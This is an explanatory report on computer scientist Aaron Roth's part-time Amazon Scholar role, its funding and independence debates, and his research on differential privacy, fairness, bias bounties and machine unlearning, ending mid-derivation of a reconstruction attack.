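# Aaron Roth and the Amazon Scholars program in responsible AI

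## How the Amazon Scholars program works and how Roth joined it in 2020

Aaron Roth is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) who studies how to build privacy and fairness into algorithms. Since July 2020 he has also worked part-time for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, as an Amazon Scholar. Amazon Scholars are academics who work for the company part-time or on sabbatical while keeping their university posts. Roth's Penn colleague Michael Kearns took up the same role a month earlier. Both work on responsible AI at Amazon, which sells the kind of technology they study. Responsible AI is the effort to keep machine-learning products from leaking personal data, failing some groups of people more than others, or doing harm in other ways.

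### The program

The economist Guido Imbens joined Amazon in 2014 while continuing to teach at Stanford, and spent part of his time on the recommendations that shoppers see. Amazon describes the Scholars program as a formal, broader version of that arrangement. The program began in 2019, according to an essay by Amazon on Columbia Engineering's website. In 2020 Amazon added a sister program, Amazon Visiting Academics, for people who do not yet have tenure or have only recently received it. By the time of the essay, apparently 2023, the two programs together had more than 250 members in 24 cities.

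The essay also makes Amazon's case for part-time posts. From the mid-2010s, deep learning drew AI professors into full-time industry jobs, in one case a whole group of roboticists at once, and universities lost people who trained the next generation. A professor who splits the week between a company and a university keeps teaching. Amazon has an interest in this argument, since it gets the expertise either way, but the problem it describes was real.

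Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholars* sets out the program's current terms. A scholar needs a PhD in a relevant field and a current post at an academic or research institution. Amazon prefers at least five years of research experience for people early in their careers and seven for established researchers. It has relaxed its criteria slightly since April 2024, when seven years was a basic requirement. Scholars may advise business leaders on strategy, work on specific technical problems from a team's plans, and guide junior researchers on methods. Many work remotely. Interested academics send in a CV, and Amazon contacts those whose expertise fits its business needs at the time.

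Amazon does not state on its program page what scholars are paid, how many hours a week they work or how long an appointment lasts. It also does not state there whether it reviews scholars' papers before publication or who owns their inventions. Some of the work does lead to patents. Roth's CV lists a US patent, filed in June 2021 with Kearns and five others, on a way to generate synthetic data (artificial records made to match the statistics of a real dataset).

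### What Roth brought with him

Roth received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2010, spent a year at Microsoft Research and joined Penn in 2011. He had already worked with other technology companies when Amazon hired him. His CV (Roth, 2025) lists consulting for Apple, Facebook and others from 2016 to 2020. In *Foundations for Private, Fair, and Robust Data Science*, a research statement from around 2020, he recalls advising Apple when it built differential privacy into its iPhone software.

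Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. Roth wrote what he calls the first PhD thesis on it. In 2014 he published its standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, with Cynthia Dwork, who helped introduce the idea in 2006.

In a 2020 Amazon Science interview, *Amazon Scholars Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth discuss the ethics*, he and Kearns explained the idea with a supermarket example. Suppose someone publishes the number of shoppers in a store at 1 p.m. each day. An outsider with enough exact totals can work backward to individuals, even though a single count looks harmless. Anyone who knows where all the other shoppers were can tell by subtraction whether you were in the store. So the publisher adds a random number to the count before releasing it.

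The formal definition fixes how much randomness is enough. Write M for the randomized computation, and D and D′ for two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is differentially private at level epsilon (ε) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The condition also holds with D and D′ swapped, so one person's presence can neither raise nor lower the chance of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy, and when ε is zero, the output cannot depend on the data.

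Suppose epsilon is 0.5 in the shopper example. Because one person changes the count by at most 1, the standard method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp symmetric peak and exponential tails, with scale 1/ε = 2. The likelihood of a noise value x is then proportional to e^(−|x|/2). Say the true count is 201 if you went to the store and 200 if you stayed home, and the published number is 203. If you went, the noise was 2, with relative likelihood e^(−1), or about 0.37. If you stayed home, it was 3, with relative likelihood e^(−1.5), or about 0.22. The ratio is e^0.5, or about 1.65, and no other published number would produce a larger one. An observer who started at even odds that you were there can therefore end up at most about 62 percent sure. The published count is still useful, since it is within 6 of the true count about 95 percent of the time.

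In the interview, Kearns proposed a rougher version, which adds a random number between −25 and 25 to the count. This would blur most counts well enough, but it fails the formal test for differential privacy at the ends of that range. A published count of 226 is possible with 201 shoppers but not with 200, so it would reveal the last shopper's presence. Laplace noise avoids this because it has no upper or lower limit, so either number of shoppers could produce any published count.

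The guarantee weakens with each release because the epsilons add up. For someone who shops every day, a week of daily counts at an epsilon of 0.5 each totals 3.5, which raises the factor from 1.65 to about 33. Anyone who runs such a system has to decide in advance how much total epsilon to allow and which releases to use it on.

Noise also helps prevent overfitting, a problem separate from privacy in which a model does well on the data used to build or choose it but worse on new data. Analysts usually guard against overfitting by keeping some data, called a holdout set, out of training and using it to test the model. But the holdout becomes less reliable when an analyst reuses it many times. If 1,000 models guess at random on a holdout of 100 yes-or-no cases, the best will get about 65 right by luck, and an analyst who picks it for that score has mistaken luck for accuracy. In *The Reusable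 Holdout*, published in *Science* in 2015, Roth, Dwork and four colleagues proposed limiting what the analyst sees. If a model scores about the same on the training data and the holdout, the analyst sees only the training score. Otherwise, the analyst sees the holdout score with noise added. Either way, the analyst learns little about particular holdout records, so the set can be used for many more tests.

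Roth and Kearns published *The Ethical Algorithm*, their book for general readers, in November 2019. They argue that designers should define a social norm precisely, build it into the algorithm as a constraint, and then measure how much worse the algorithm performs. Kearns gives a lending example in Amazon Science's *Michael Kearns*. An ordinary lending model minimizes prediction errors, while a fair one could minimize them on the condition that it wrongly rejects creditworthy applicants at the same rate in every racial group. This condition raises the overall error, and somebody has to decide whether the gain in fairness is worth it.

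The lending condition is a case of group fairness, a requirement on how a model's errors are spread across groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. The designer picks a statistic, often the rate of wrong rejections or wrong approvals, and requires it to be roughly equal across groups. Much of the appeal of this approach is that it is easy to check. But Roth wrote in his research statement that it "promises essentially nothing to individuals". He gives the example of a lender who must approve men and women at equal rates, and also blue and green people. If the four combinations are equally common, the lender can approve every blue man and every green woman and reject everyone else. Half of each group then gets a loan, which meets the requirement, but no green man gets one. Roth and Kearns named this "fairness gerrymandering" in a 2018 paper with Seth Neel and Steven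 Wu.

### Why the two men joined

Kearns became an Amazon Scholar in June 2020 and Roth in July, the month Penn also made Roth a full professor. In the interview, Roth said he had spent most of his career as a theorist, asking what was possible in principle. AWS attracted him because "it's where the rubber meets the road". He hoped to influence products that matter and to bring back problems that would improve the theory. He said researchers in his field can open a paper with a fairness problem and then solve a narrow technical one with little connection to the world, and admitted, "I am sometimes guilty of this myself." Working with deployed systems could plausibly help him avoid this.

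Kearns, by contrast, had a parallel career in quantitative finance. That work drew on his general knowledge of machine learning, while Amazon offered him practical work on the topics he was researching. He called himself a longtime fan of the company and knew people there. He wanted to help put fairness and privacy into AWS and consumer products, and to take part in Amazon's dealings with regulators and policy makers. A professor who advises a government on how to regulate algorithms has a different kind of authority when a regulated company also pays him.

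Roth is still an Amazon Scholar at AWS, according to a 2026 conference biography (Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Aaron Roth*) and the Simons Foundation's *Aaron Roth, Ph.D*.

### The money

Amazon funded Roth before it employed him. His CV lists a 2019–2020 Amazon Research Award for a project on practical fairness guarantees in machine learning, but gives no amount. Boston University's *Funding Opportunity* describes the 2025 awards as unrestricted gifts to the researcher's institution. Under those rules, Amazon keeps no rights in the results and encourages recipients to publish. The 2019 terms may have differed.

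Around 2023, AWS gave Penn's engineering school $700,000 for ten PhD students working on trustworthy AI, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon provides gift to 10 Penn engineering PhD students*. Kearns and Roth advised two of them, Natalie Collina and Georgy Noarov.

The third tie is through the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine. In 2019 NSF and Amazon started a joint program on fairness in AI. NSF's Henry Kautz told Nextgov that each side planned to contribute about $10 million over three years (*How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*, 2021). In 2022 the program funded "Breaking the tradeoff barrier in algorithmic fairness", a project by Roth and Kearns on ways to help one group without making predictions worse for another.

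Amazon's share of that grant is not public, but published figures allow a guess. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* lists the award at $392,992. NSF's call for proposals set a minimum project budget of $600,000, and its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains that NSF's award listings leave out Amazon's part. If $392,992 is NSF's part and the project met the minimum, Amazon added at least $207,000. Similarly, the thirteen awards listed for 2022 add up to about $6.3 million, while NSF announced up to $9.5 million, which would put Amazon's share of that round at about a third.

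The terms of the joint program are far more explicit than those of the Scholars program. NSF ran the peer review alone, and Amazon could neither observe it nor read the proposals. People with Amazon posts could apply only in their role at their main employer, which for Roth and Kearns meant as Penn professors. Grantees had to publish their results promptly and release their code under an open-source license. They could patent inventions, but had to give NSF and Amazon a free, non-exclusive license. Amazon could ask for progress reports, calls and site visits. Its researchers could advise a project if the grantee wanted them to, but the grantee didn't have to take the advice.

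### The argument over independence

Critics attacked the joint program as soon as NSF and Amazon announced it. According to VentureBeat, researchers objected that Amazon was paying only part of the prize money but would review budgets, negotiate terms and supply project advisers. AIwire (2019) reported that the rule keeping Amazon out of the selection did little to calm them, because they worried about company influence over what would count as fair AI. The Intercept (2019) grouped the announcement with similar ones by Microsoft, Facebook, Google and IBM, all within about a year.

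The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler made the general case against letting industry frame AI research in *Nature* that May. In the extract in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), he accepts that companies have an essential contribution to make, but says they "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" on their own systems' effects. He called for public funding of organizations that work on fair AI, for peer review, and for governments to make companies share enough data for outsiders to hold them to account. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla went further in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares big technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They argue that a company can shape a field without dictating any findings, by choosing whom to support and which questions look worth asking.

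NSF's answer was partly procedural, in that it kept Amazon out of peer review, which protected the choice among proposals but not the choice of subject. The other part was practical. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* argues that companies can apply results faster when researchers frame their questions around real systems and real data. That is probably true, but it partly supports Benkler's complaint, which was about the framing. The call for proposals carried Amazon's logo and included the sentence "Funded projects will enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". A researcher who suspected that some system should not exist would have had trouble writing a proposal to fit.

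Roth and Kearns did not address this criticism in the 2020 interview. They gave the same reasons for holding two posts as for joining, that theory improves through contact with practice and that someone inside a company can change what it ships. When AWS announced its gift to the Penn students, Kearns said they were "creating the knowledge that industry requires", a remark that critics could also quote to support their case.

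There is little evidence that Amazon steered Roth's research. He was writing about privacy a decade before he joined and about fairness from 2016. His CV lists grants from NSF, the Defense Department's research agency, the Sloan and Simons foundations, and Google. His research statement uses an Amazon résumé screener that marked applicants down for the word "women" as a cautionary example. It seems more likely that Amazon picked someone whose research questions already suited it, the milder of the effects the Abdallas describe. Outsiders can't check whether the company has ever held back or softened a paper, though a published rule on review would help settle that.

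Because Roth holds two posts, it is also hard to tell whether a given paper is Amazon work or university work. Roth's CV lists more than a hundred papers without affiliations. In the rest of this report, a paper counts as Amazon work if it names an Amazon affiliation or co-author, or if Amazon lists it. The 2023 essay on lessons from AWS, which Roth and Kearns published on Amazon's site, qualifies. Most of Roth's papers do not, and they are university work. Funding from the joint program does not by itself make a paper Amazon work, because the program's terms required Roth to do that research as a Penn professor.

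## Training methods with privacy and fairness guarantees, 2020 to 2023

By that test, all seven papers in this section are Amazon work. They put the approach of *The Ethical Algorithm* into practice. In *Publications*, Roth lists six of them in conference proceedings.

### Synthetic records that match noisy statistics

A health agency might want to let researchers look up any statistic like the share of patients who are women in their thirties with diabetes. Statisticians call this a three-way marginal because it fixes the values of three columns. A table with a few dozen columns can have millions of these. The obvious private method adds noise to every answer, but each answer uses some of the total epsilon, so giving more answers means adding more noise to each.

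Aydore, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Query Release Through Adaptive Projection*, tested an alternative on Adult, a standard set of 48,842 census records. At an epsilon of 0.1, their formulas put the typical noise at 0.13 percentage points for a single answer, but at 34 points for each of 62,876 answers, which makes the answers useless. (Like the other privacy papers here, this one uses a slightly looser form of differential privacy, which adds a tiny constant, δ, to the right-hand side of the definition. For Adult, δ is about one in 2.4 billion.)

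Their method, relaxed adaptive projection (RAP), measures only a small part of the statistics and builds synthetic records to match them:

1. Start with 1,000 random records. Each column holds probabilities instead of a definite value, so a record can be 70 percent female and 30 percent male.
2. Compare the synthetic answers with the real ones, add noise to each gap, and pick the statistics with the largest noisy gaps.
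3. Measure those statistics on the real data, again with noise.
4. Adjust the synthetic records by gradient descent, a series of small improvements, until they match all the noisy measurements so far as closely as possible.
5. Return to step 2. After the last round, draw definite values at random from the probabilities.

The fractional records make step 4 possible. Finding the best-fitting set of ordinary records requires searching an enormous number of combinations. With fractional records, a three-way marginal becomes an average of simple products. For example, a record that is 70 percent female, 50 percent thirty-something and 20 percent diabetic counts as 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.07 of a match. These products change smoothly as the fractions change, so standard deep-learning software can compute which adjustments improve the fit.

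RAP gains accuracy mainly by measuring fewer statistics. With ten rounds of 25 statistics and half the privacy budget used in step 2, the typical noise is about 3 points per answer instead of 34. Fitting then removes some of the remaining noise, because all the answers have to come from one dataset. If the noisy counts of men and women don't add up to the noisy total, no dataset can match all three, and the best fit lands in between. Step 4 works only with numbers that already contain noise, so it uses none of the privacy budget. The privacy guarantee holds even when gradient descent finds a poor fit, although the answers are then less accurate.

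Aydore and colleagues tested RAP on the Adult dataset and on Loans, which has 42,535 records and 48 columns, mostly at strict privacy settings (epsilons of 0.05 and 0.1). They scored each method by its largest error on any statistic. RAP beat FEM, an earlier method that also scales to very large sets of statistics, in every comparison, and its lead was largest at small epsilons and with many statistics. But two versions of HDMM, another method, beat RAP on the only set that HDMM's existing code could handle, the 62,876 three-way marginals on Adult. RAP is therefore a method for very large sets of statistics, and it handled about 20 million statistics on some datasets.

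The reported errors are somewhat optimistic because, for both RAP and FEM, the graphs show the best result from several settings. Choosing settings by checking errors on the real data also leaks a little information, which the stated epsilon does not include.

RAP also has to divide numerical columns such as income into bins, which slow it down if they are narrow and lose detail if they are wide. *Private Synthetic Data for Multitask Learning and Marginal Queries* (Vietri, Archambeau and colleagues, 2022) introduced RAP++, a successor that uses thresholds such as "income of at most $50,000" instead of bins. A threshold is a step that is flat on either side, so gradient descent has no slope to follow there. RAP++ replaces the step with a gentle S-curve and doubles its steepness whenever progress stalls.

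On census data from five large states, RAP++ ran two to five times faster than the best comparable methods. Linear models trained on its synthetic data did especially well at predicting income, a task where the numerical columns matter. An older method called PGM was slightly better for predicting employment, where those columns don't matter. More complex models did no better than linear ones when trained on the synthetic data, even where they did better on the original data. Vietri and colleagues left that problem open. *Private Regression via Data-Dependent Sufficient Statistic Perturbation* (2024) reported that the field still lacked a full account of what makes private synthetic data good for training. Most work until then had compared methods and put limits on their errors.

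### Training on private data directly

Simple models also did well without synthetic data. Gradient boosting builds a predictor in rounds, each of which fits a new model to the remaining errors and adds it to the total. Practitioners usually boost decision trees, but Rho, Archambeau and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially private gradient boosting on linear learners for tabular data analysis*, found that under strict privacy, boosted linear models beat private boosted trees on five yes-or-no prediction tasks. Boosting linear models is ordinarily pointless, because a sum of linear models is another linear model, and a single fit already finds the best one. Tang, Aydore and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Differentially Private Regression via Gradient Boosting*, got a similar result for predicting numbers and explained that boosting helps because of the way private methods limit values. A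 private method has to cap every value at a limit chosen without looking at the data, since the noise must be large enough to hide the largest value allowed. Suppose the values are all near 50 and the cap is 10. A single fit gives an estimate of 10. In the next round the remaining errors are near 40, the cap cuts them to 10, and the estimate rises to 20. After five rounds it is about right. Tang and colleagues used the same settings on 33 datasets, and boosting reduced the error on a majority of them at every privacy level tested. Trees do worse because more complicated algorithms need more noise.

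Image classifiers are harder to train privately. For each training image, the software computes a gradient, which is the change in the model's weights that would reduce the error, and then adjusts the weights by the total of these gradients. To make this private, a developer caps the size of each image's gradient and adds noise to the total. This method works fairly well for language models. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) describes how researchers privately fine-tuned models such as BERT and GPT-2, which had already been trained on public text, with only modest losses in performance.

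*Mixed Differential Privacy in Computer Vision* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2022) suggests that images differ from text because a language model always produces a sequence of words, whereas an image model needs a new final layer for every new set of categories. The paper's method, AdaMix, assumes that the developer has a few labeled public images of the same categories, two or five per category in the experiments. It starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, and trains only the final layer.

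For a simplified version of AdaMix, Golatkar and colleagues prove that after enough training, the noise adds on average at most an amount proportional to

√d × τ × ‖w* − w₀‖ / (N√ρ).

d is the number of weights being trained, τ is the cap on each gradient, and ‖w* − w₀‖ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. N is the number of training images, and ρ is a privacy budget that grows with epsilon. AdaMix uses the public images to shrink all three factors in the numerator. It trains on them first, which brings w₀ closer to w*. At each step it sets τ at the 90th percentile of the public images' gradient sizes. It also uses those gradients to find the few directions in which the weights most need to move, and confines the private gradients and the noise to those directions, which lowers the effective d. Training on the public images first helped most in the experiments.

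The table gives the added error compared with ordinary training without privacy, averaged over six datasets. The last row is calculated from the error rates Golatkar and colleagues report.

| Training method | Added error, epsilon 1 | Added error, epsilon 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All images treated as private | 311% | 167% |
| AdaMix | 92% | 68% |
| Public images only | 102% | 102% |

AdaMix cuts the added error by 70 percent at an epsilon of 1 and by 59 percent at an epsilon of 3, which roughly matches Amazon's figure of 60 to 70 percent. But the baseline is weak because it treats even the public images as private. Training on only the few public images already reduces the added error to 102 percent. Adding the private images, which are more than ten times as numerous, reduces it by only another 10 percentage points at an epsilon of 1.

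The private images help more at an epsilon of 3. On MIT-67, which has 67 categories of indoor scenes, training on public images alone gives an error of 44 percent, and adding the private images with AdaMix lowers it to 33 percent. Ordinary training, without privacy protection, gives 25 percent. Golatkar and colleagues write that training on public images alone always beat treating all the images as private, but at an epsilon of 3 their results show the fully private method slightly ahead on three of the six datasets.

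What counts as public data is also disputed. *Position* (2022), a critique of private training that builds on public data, questions whether a model first trained on large web-scraped datasets should be called private. Noise added only in later training does not protect someone whose photo is in the scraped data. *Position* warns that advertising such models as private could cause harm and erode trust in differential privacy. It adds that the models that benefit most from this approach are too large to run on people's own devices, so users would have to send their private data to someone with more computing power. AWS and other cloud companies sell that computing power.

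Golatkar and colleagues partly anticipated the first objection. They note that data from public sources may still need privacy guarantees, and they use "public" to mean data that raise no privacy concerns, such as synthetic images or collections made for public use. This answers the objection well for the few labeled images per category, but not for the underlying network, which was trained on ImageNet pictures taken from the web.

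### Lowering the error of the worst-off group

The fairness papers start from the problem that equalizing error rates across groups, the usual rule, sometimes requires making a model worse for the groups it serves well. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) instead minimize the error of whichever group has the highest error, a goal Martinez and colleagues had recently proposed.

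Suppose 90 percent of people belong to one group and 10 percent to another. Model A has an error rate of 10 percent on the large group and 30 percent on the small one, while model B has error rates of 18 and 20 percent. Ordinary training minimizes average error, so it selects A, which averages 12 percent against 18.2 percent for B. Minimax fairness minimizes the highest group error, so it selects B. Neither model satisfies a rule requiring equal error rates, and raising B's error on the large group to 20 percent to satisfy it would help nobody. The algorithm can find B, but people have to decide whether making 10 fewer mistakes about the small group justifies making 72 more about the large one in a population of 1,000.

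It finds B through a repeated game between two procedures. In each round, the "learner" picks the model with the lowest weighted error. The "regulator" then multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × error), where η is a step size, so that groups with high errors count for more in the next round. The weights start at the group sizes, 0.9 and 0.1, so the learner picks A at first. If η is 1, the small group's share of the weight rises from 10 percent to 45 percent after ten rounds. B becomes the better choice at 44 percent, so the learner picks B from then on. The finished predictor chooses at random among the models from all rounds. After 1,000 rounds, it uses A only 1 percent of the time, and the small group's error is 20.1 percent.

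With K groups, the worst group's error is within α of the lowest possible after ln K / (2α²) rounds. For two groups and an α of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds. The proof assumes that the learner can find the best model in every round. It can for linear regression, but for yes-or-no predictions it has to approximate. How well the result holds for new people depends mostly on the size of the smallest group.

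Diana and colleagues compared the two rules on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, where the task was to predict which of 4,904 people would reoffend within two years. They protected groups by race and by sex at once. The minimax model's error rate ranged from 29.5 percent in the best group to about 32.5 percent in the worst. The equal-error model had an error rate of about 38 to 39 percent in every group, so the minimax model was more accurate for every group.

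These errors are on the training data, and the gap probably overstates the case against equalizing errors. By the paper's reasoning, one can equalize errors by making the minimax model less accurate for the better-served groups, which would leave every group's error rate near 32.5 percent. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from the particular equal-error algorithm.

A second version of the method sets a ceiling on every group's error and minimizes the average error within that limit. The ceiling can also apply to false positives, which on COMPAS are people wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. With no ceiling, the worst group's false-positive rate was about 37 percent. A ceiling of 5 percent brought the overall error to 39 percent, and a ceiling of zero brought it to 44 percent. A court or agency could use these results to see how much overall error comes with each level of protection.

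*OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a fairness toolkit, points out that reweighting does nothing for some models, because ordinary training already gives them the lowest possible worst-group error. For example, if a model fits its training data perfectly, every group's training error is zero, so reweighting has nothing to correct, even if errors on new people differ widely between groups.

### Fairness when the sensitive attribute is missing

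The minimax method requires data on which group each person belongs to, and many companies don't have it. US law bars lenders from using race as an input to consumer lending models, and many consumer businesses prefer not to ask. A common workaround is to guess each person's race from their surname and address, but a model that appears fair when tested on these guesses can be quite unfair to the real groups.

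*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) describes a proxy for race that doesn't have to be right about any one person. Suppose a lending model makes mistakes about 200 applicants, 50 of them Black, and there are 400 Black applicants in all. The error rate for Black applicants is 50/400, or 12.5 percent. A proxy that gives every applicant a number between 0 and 1 will reproduce that rate if its numbers add up to 50 over the 200 mistakes and to 400 over all applicants.

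The proxy is hard to build because it must accurately count the mistakes of every model that a later developer might train. An organization that holds the sensitive data trains the proxy, again through a game between two procedures. One adjusts the proxy, and the other searches for the model whose mistakes the proxy counts least accurately. Developers without the sensitive data can then use the proxy instead.

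Diana and colleagues tested this on six prediction tasks with census survey data from New York State, using race, sex and age as the sensitive attributes. When the task was to predict income, the age proxy worked almost as well as the real ages. With the race proxy, the gap in error between groups was about 0.3 percentage points larger than with real data on race, and the overall error was about 1 point higher. With the sex proxy, the smallest gap a developer could reach was about 0.7 points larger. An ordinary regression that predicted the attribute with no special constraint often did well too.

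On some other tasks the proxy failed, and the resulting models broke the fairness limits. Each time, the organization training the proxy could have spotted the failure beforehand. But if later applicants differ from the people in the original data, a developer who has only the proxy may not notice that it has stopped working. Diana and colleagues call proxies a "second best solution", for use only when nobody can collect the real attribute, and warn that a company could use them to discriminate on purpose.

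## Correcting models and deleting data, 2022 to 2024

A company that has trained a private or fair model will probably have to change it later, because someone finds errors in it or asks the company to delete their data. Much of Roth's Amazon work from 2022 to 2024 deals with these changes. He and Kearns gave some of the background in *Responsible AI in the wild*, a late-2023 Amazon Science essay. They wrote that working at AWS had changed their research agenda, and drew three lessons from that experience.

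Fairness research usually assumes a table with columns for race, sex or age, but many AWS services work on speech, text or images, which often carry no demographic labels. For its speech transcription service, AWS mainly compares accents, which are easier to detect in a recording than demographic traits and affect the software's performance more directly. It collects speech from representative speakers with many regional and foreign accents, over different phones and with different background noise, and has every word transcribed. It then compares the word error rate, roughly the share of words the software gets wrong, across accents. Some speakers also report their own race and gender, so AWS can check those groups too. Roth and Kearns advise against guessing race from a voice, a more cautious position than in their 2021 work on proxies.

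Another lesson is that customers use services in conditions the developer can't foresee. A hospital might use the transcription service for doctors' spoken notes on a floor where new imaging equipment hums at an unusual frequency. If AWS never tested with that noise, the software may make more mistakes there, and the increase may be larger for some accents than for others.

The third is that outsiders now run their own tests. Journalists, academics and nonprofits can access a service, test it on data they have collected, and publish the failures before the developer hears of them. Roth and Kearns call this healthy, though they add that they have been subject to it themselves. They had already proposed a way to make such testing less adversarial.

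### Bias bounties

Many software companies run bug bounties, which reward people who report security flaws. A bias bounty rewards people who find groups on which a model does badly. Twitter ran one for a week in 2021 on its image-cropping software, with written entries and human judges. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, designed a version that judges entries and corrects the model automatically, so that it could run all the time. It works like this:

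1. An outsider submits two pieces of software. One, called g, picks out a group of people from the model's inputs. The other, h, is a model that makes better predictions for that group.
2. The organizer tests the claim on a holdout set. The entry passes if the group's share of the population, multiplied by the drop in its error, reaches a threshold ε (unrelated to the epsilon of differential privacy).
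3. The organizer puts a new rule at the front of the model: for anyone in g, use h, and for everyone else, use the old model. After several entries the model is a list of such rules, called a decision list.
4. The organizer checks whether the new rule has harmed any group from an earlier entry. If it has, another rule points that group back to the earlier version that served it best.

Requiring g stops people from cherry-picking a few bad predictions, because the same problem has to appear in the group on data they haven't seen. Requiring h separates fixable errors from unfixable ones. For example, a face recognition system does badly on blurry photographs, but so would any replacement.

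Suppose the model in use is A from the minimax example, and someone submits the small group, a tenth of the population, together with model B. The group's error falls from 30 to 20 percent, which lowers total error from 12 to 11 percent. The large group's error stays at 10 percent because A still makes its predictions. Minimax fairness had to trade one group against the other because it chose between fixed models, whereas the decision list can use both. But using the list requires knowing whether each person is in the group, so a lender that can't legally use race as an input couldn't apply a rule like this to a racial group.

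Because error can't fall below zero, a model that starts with error ℓ₀ can accept at most ℓ₀/ε updates if each one removes at least ε. For example, a model that starts at 20 percent error can accept at most 20 updates of one percentage point each. An organizer who pays $1,000 per point knows in advance that the total can't exceed $20,000. When participants stop submitting improvements, either the model is as accurate as its inputs allow or none of them has found a way to improve it, and the organizer generally can't tell which.

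These figures treat the error rates as known, but the organizer only estimates them from the holdout set, which many entrants will try to beat. Globus-Harris and colleagues protect it by telling entrants only whether an entry passed, and by capping the number that can pass. They prove that the check is then reliable for U entries, except with probability δ, if the holdout set has at least

65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

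records. With δ at 5 percent, going from a thousand entries to a million raises this number by only about 65 percent. Small improvements are much harder to verify. For a million entries, a threshold of five points takes about 9 million records, and a threshold of one point takes more than a billion. This is a worst-case guarantee, and adding noise to the checks would reduce the second figure about tenfold, but few organizations have that much spare data.

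Step 4 matters because groups overlap. Suppose young people are a fifth of the population, and women are half of the population and half of the young people. An early entry has cut the error to 10 percent for both young men and young women. A later entry cuts the error for women from 20 to 15 percent, but its model is wrong about 25 percent of young women, so the error for young people rises to 17.5 percent. The organizer then adds a rule that uses the previous version for all young people, which brings their error back to 10 percent. The rule also lowers the error for women to 12 percent, because young women now get better predictions.

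Such repairs were common in tests on US census data with 11 groups defined by race, sex and age. One weakness was that a group's final error could depend on the order in which groups were submitted. Globus-Harris and colleagues tried two orders when predicting employment in New York, and they describe the final errors as quite similar. The overall error differed by only 0.04 points, but the error for Black New Yorkers differed by 6.5 points. A group also gets no protection until someone submits it. In Oregon, the error for Native people rose when the models for young and middle-aged people were submitted before theirs.

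### Two classroom tests

The first trial took place in 2022 in a Penn course on ethical algorithms, with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams cut its model's error from 28.0 to 16.7 percent in 15 updates. The first two updates, one for men and one for women, together covered everyone in the data and produced 97 percent of the gain. The team had mostly replaced a weak starting model with better ones for everybody. The other 13 updates, for groups such as real estate agents and office clerks, reduced the error by 0.3 points in total.

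*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial held in spring 2023. The 139 students worked in 45 teams to predict the incomes of people in southern US states from 485,906 census records. Every submission went both to a model shared by all the teams and to the team's own model. The shared model started out fairly accurate, so improving it was hard. The teams made 6,914 submissions, but only 20 updates, from 11 teams, got into the shared model. One team used a script to send 3,137 submissions, which caused a long queue for everyone else.

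The shared model finished ahead of every team's own model, as the theory suggests it should, since it can combine the best parts of each. But on fresh test data it won by only 0.01 percent, with a squared error of 17,010.49 against 17,012.32 for the best team. Its lead had been 48 on the holdout data used to judge entries, compared with about 2 on the test data, so most of the apparent advantage was probably overfitting. The organizers had told all the teams how much each successful entry reduced the error, which reveals more about the holdout data than the yes-or-no answers in the 2022 proof. They now recommend a daily limit on entries.

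Human judgment helped, since entries that students built by hand passed 25.8 percent of the time, compared with 13.6 percent for automated ones. But it also misled students, many of whom looked for groups that face discrimination. When they used sex to define a group, they chose women 96 percent of the time. A model can predict low pay accurately, so an underpaid group doesn't necessarily have high prediction error. All 95 entries that used hearing disability selected people without one, perhaps because the students misread the census codes.

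A bias bounty can only find errors that show up in the organizer's data. If the data includes few members of a group, or leaves out the facts that would predict their outcomes, no entry can fix that. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth suggest collecting better data on groups whose error stays high after many people have searched. Groups are also harder to define in images than in census tables, because images have no columns to define them by.

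The organizer chooses the data, the measure of error and the size of the reward. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), an overview of such programs, reports concerns that companies face a conflict of interest when they run their own and have little incentive to use the results. One proposed remedy is for affected communities to own the programs. The automatic corrections in the 2022 design partly address the second concern, but only once a company has agreed to use that design.

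### How deletion can expose a record

Privacy laws in Europe and California let people ask a company to delete their data. A model trained on the data may still reflect it, so researchers developed machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer depends on the deleted data. The usual goal is to produce the model that the company would have got by retraining without that person's data. A company can retrain a simple model, but retraining a large neural network takes a lot of computation, so most research is on faster methods.

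*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed that even perfect retraining can expose the person who asked for deletion. The attacker has the model's weights from before and after the deletion and a sample of other people from the same population, but none of the training data. Roth and Kearns are among the six authors, all of whom list Amazon affiliations.

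Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of a person's features, shows why this works. Write x for the deleted person's features and y for the value the model was meant to predict. Let β⁺ be the weights before the deletion and β⁻ the weights after it. The original weights satisfy Cβ⁺ = b, where C is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over everyone in the data and b is the sum of xᵢyᵢ. Deleting one person subtracts xxᵀ from C and xy from b, so the new weights satisfy (C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = b − xy. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

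C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻) x.

The bracket is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted person. The right-hand side is therefore that person's record multiplied by one number. Most models include a constant feature that equals 1 for everyone, so the entry for that feature equals the multiplier.

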